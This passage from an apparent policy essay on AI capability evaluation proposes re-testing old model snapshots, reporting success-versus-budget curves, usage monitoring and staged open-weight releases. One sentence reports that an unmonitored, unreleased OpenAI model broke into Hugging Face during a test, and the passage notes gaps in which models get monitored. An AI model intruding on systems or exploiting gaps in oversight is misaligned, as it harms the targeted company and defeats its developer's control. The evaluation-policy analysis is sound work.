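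Scheduled re-testing can measure the gains directly. The developer or an outside evaluator runs the old snapshot on the original tasks with the best current scaffold and a larger budget. At the prices AISI paid for its hacking tests, this would cost a few thousand dollars. Developing a good scaffold would cost more, but evaluators can often adapt one they have built for a newer model. Amodei wants developers to host embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic has begun working with some. If they keep their access after release, they could repeat tests without the deadline of a few days that limits most pre-launch work.

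Re-testing would also supply the missing data. If developers published each snapshot's scores at launch and one year later, forecasters could estimate typical gains for each kind of task, and margins could be narrower where gains were small. But staff and evaluators usually want to work on the newest model. The old one still deserves attention if it has weaker protections or public weights.

Monitoring how people use a model can reveal ways to elicit its capabilities that no evaluator thought of. OpenAI's monitoring system examines every token and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. However, a developer's decision about which models to monitor depends on an estimate of what they can do. According to Constantin, OpenAI wasn't monitoring the unreleased model that broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, because it had underestimated the model's abilities.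 Someone may also do serious harm before an alert leads to any action.

The easiest improvement is to report the full curve of success rate against budget, since the evaluators' existing runs contain most of the data. Suppose the snapshot in the first example scored 45% at $10 per task and gained 6 points with each tenfold increase in spending. If the trend continued, an attacker spending $1,000 per task would reach 57%, leaving only 3 points for better methods. A single score would not show this. The curve can't show what a new scaffold or fine-tuning would add, so it replaces only part of the margin.

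A developer that plans to publish a model's weights has to allow for later gains beforehand. It can fine-tune the model the way an attacker would, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. It can also offer the model through its own servers for several months first, which would give outsiders time to find better prompts and scaffolds while the developer could still decide to keep the weights private.
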